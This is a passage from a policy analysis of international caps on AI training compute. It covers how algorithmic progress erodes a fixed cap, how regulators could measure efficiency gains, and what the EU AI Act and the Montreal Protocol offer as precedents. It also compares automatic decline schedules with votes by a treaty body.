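Decisions also take time to come into force. If that takes L years, the drift is g^(T+L) just before a correction and still g^L just after it. If a committee meets every two months and its decisions take six months to apply, effective compute grows to 2.1 times the intended level at the low rate, 4.6 times at the middle rate and 15 times at the high rate. In this example, shortening the six-month delay would reduce the drift more than meeting more often would.

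How much a delay in lowering the cap matters depends on where the cap starts. MIRI's cap is low enough that developers would need 5.7 years at the low rate of algorithmic progress to match the 2025 frontier, so a year without lowering the cap uses up a little under a fifth of that margin. At the middle rate, it uses up more than a third. A cap set at the frontier has no margin, so a year's delay at either rate lets developers go well past the frontier.

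A late cut also can't undo earlier training. *The Closing Window* points out that the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, other states may never be able to verify that every copy is gone. A frontier model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a small cluster. The highest effective compute the cap ever permits therefore matters much more than the average over the year.

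This is a reason to cut early. At the start of each year, the conference could set the cap at the level it expects to be right at the year's end. If it assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year, it would cut the cap to a third on the first day. If the true rate were tenfold, effective compute at the cap would end the year 3.3 times too high, compared with ten times if the conference had waited. The drawback is that developers would spend most of the year under a tighter limit than intended.

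Drift seems unlikely to fade by itself, so the reviews would have to continue for as long as the cap did. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) takes a catalogue of past innovations and counts how many of them researchers could have developed under caps of various sizes. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though they may slow it somewhat.

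### What a regulator could measure

A cap makes the efficiency rate easier to measure in one respect. If the largest training runs all stop at the same limit, any improvement in the best new models has to come from better methods or data.

The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues shows how the calculation might go. It looked at models with similar training compute and found that their capability scores rose by about 0.4 units a year. With the study's estimate that k, the effect of compute on the score, is 0.168, this implies

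g = e^(0.4/0.168) ≈ 11

so the regulator would have to divide the cap by about 11 after a year. The study's direct estimate from falling compute requirements is about the same, but Ho and colleagues consider that method quite unreliable because they have so few models to compare. A regulator would also need its own estimate of k, which it could get from runs of different sizes below the cap.

Frequent reviews make algorithmic progress harder to measure. Ho and colleagues warn that a careless version of their method could extrapolate a fivefold saving between two models released a month apart to an improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, a year. A body that meets every two months should therefore work from a trend over a year or more, and use the meetings to look for results that don't fit it.

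If the cap had to fall threefold each year, Scher and colleagues write, the minimum size of the chip clusters that governments monitor would have to fall at the same rate. Their limit of 16 H100-equivalents would reach a single chip after two and a half years, or after 14 months if it fell tenfold a year. Koopmanschap and Barten find that undeclared facilities become harder to detect as the cap falls.

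### Two precedents

Most arms-control limits can stay fixed, and there are fewer precedents for limits that must change over time. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which Scher and colleagues cite as a model for numerical caps, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. That limit could stay fixed because a kiloton does as much damage now as it did in 1974.

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold by delegated act, a rule the Commission adopts under powers the Act gives it. Parliament and the member states' governments don't have to vote for the change, but Article 97 gives them three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. At the low rate of algorithmic progress, training would become 1.3 to 1.7 times as efficient during a wait of three to six months, so this procedure would be fast enough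 for a cap. At the middle rate, training would become 1.8 to 3.2 times as efficient, which is tolerable if the cap starts with some margin.

The Commission has not yet used its power to change the threshold, which was still 10^25 FLOP in late July 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force. At the low rate of algorithmic progress, that much compute could by then achieve about nine times as much as at the start. The Commission's own study, by Erben, Negele and colleagues, recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

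This may not be neglect, because Heim and Koessler read the Act as aimed at models at or above the frontier at the time, which would mean the threshold should rise. The European example therefore shows that officials can have a quick procedure, but it is weak evidence on whether they would use one to tighten a limit over the objections of the companies it restricts.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the better precedent for that. It began with a schedule under which industrialised countries would freeze their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) at 1986 levels, then cut it to 80% of those levels from mid-1993 and to 50% from mid-1998.

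Article 2 also lets the parties tighten the schedule for any chemical already on the list, which the protocol calls an adjustment. If they can't reach consensus, two-thirds of the parties voting can decide, provided that, under the current rule, they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. The parties used this power quickly, agreeing in 1990 to end CFC consumption by 2000 and in 1992 to bring the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996.

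Scher and colleagues draw on the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on outer space for their revision clause. They could borrow from the ozone treaty, which, unlike those, lets members tighten a limit by a binding vote that no single power can veto. An outvoted power could still withdraw, which probably limits how hard the others would push for a tighter limit.

The protocol's timetable is too slow for compute caps, though. A party has to circulate its proposal six months before the meeting, and the adjustment takes effect six months after the formal notice of the decision. With yearly meetings, a cut would take about a year at best, and about two years if the evidence for it arrived just after the deadline for proposals. In that time, algorithmic efficiency would improve three- to ninefold at the low rate and 10- to 100-fold at the middle rate.

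An adjustment also cannot add a new chemical. That takes an amendment, which each country must ratify. An AI treaty with the same rule could tighten its limit on training compute by vote, but it would need a new round of ratification to limit something else, such as the compute that models use when answering.

Limits on CFCs were also easier to tighten because chemical companies had substitutes to sell. An AI company barred from training a larger model has no obvious substitute except better algorithms, which are the reason the cap has to be lowered.

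### A schedule or a vote?

An agreement could avoid most of these delays by writing the decline rate into its text. A cut of about 9% a month would offset threefold algorithmic progress a year, 17% would offset tenfold progress and 29% would offset sixtyfold progress. The cap would then keep falling without a vote, even if talks stalled, and a government that wanted to slow the decline would have to persuade the others. Developers would know the limit years in advance and could plan for it.

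A schedule also gives bad officials less discretion. In discussing regulation within the United States, the AI Futures Project says it thinks rules based on officials' assessments of risk would be ideal if the government implemented them well, but are less robust to malice or incompetence because the assessments are subjective.

The main argument for discretion is that nobody knows how fast algorithms are improving, and therefore how fast the cap should fall. A cap lowered threefold a year would become much too loose if algorithms improve tenfold a year, while one lowered tenfold a year would be 37 times too strict after three years if they improve threefold. Heim and Koessler add that better algorithms set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold has to fall. The threshold can fall more slowly, or even rise, if society gets better at defending itself against the misuse of AI, and a fixed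 schedule can't be adjusted for this.

Someone also has to be able to stop the schedule. A cap that starts at MIRI's proposed 10^24 FLOP and falls threefold each year would reach 10^20 FLOP after 8.4 years, and no government could enforce a cap that low.

Heim and Koessler mention another kind of automatic rule, which sets the threshold at the compute of the largest existing model or at a tenth of it. This may suit reporting duties, but it doesn't work for a cap. A cap set at the largest model's compute stops moving as soon as developers obey it, while one set at a tenth drops tenfold each time they obey it, if only recent models count.

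Under a high cap, training runs can last long enough that any schedule would lower the limit while they are still under way. A run at Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 H100-equivalents almost four months, and a schedule that cuts the cap threefold each year would lower it by nearly a third in that time. The agreement would have to state whether the limit on the first or the last day of a run applies. Using the first day seems fairer, and developers wouldn't have to abandon runs that were legal when they began, but it would also encourage them to start long runs early.

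The Montreal Protocol combined a default schedule with a vote that could speed it up. A compute treaty could do the same. The cap would be divided by three each year by default, an expert board could order further cuts, and slowing the decline would require consensus. If algorithmic progress turned out to be tenfold a year, the board would have to cut the cap by a further factor of 3.3 each year, but the cap would still fall if the board did nothing. This looks better than any procedure in the published proposals, although governments may be reluctant to sign a treaty whose limits tighten automatically.

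Neither approach deals well with a sudden discovery. A threefold schedule would need nearly two years to offset another jump as large as the transformer. A board could respond faster, but only after learning of the discovery, which the discoverer has strong reason to keep secret. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 12 days, so a developer could finish about thirty runs between yearly conferences. A review that starts after the discovery may therefore be too late to prevent the first model that uses it.

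A safety margin would help more. Heim and Koessler suggest lowering thresholds by a factor of about ten to allow for future improvements in how finished models are refined. A margin of that size would also absorb one algorithmic advance as large as the transformer, if ordinary progress hadn't already used it up.

The other option is to tie the cap to the approval of new methods. MIRI's whitelist of training methods would make this possible. When the technical body adds a method to the list, it could lower the cap by the amount of compute the method saves. The cut would take effect before anyone could lawfully use the method in a run above 10^22 FLOP.
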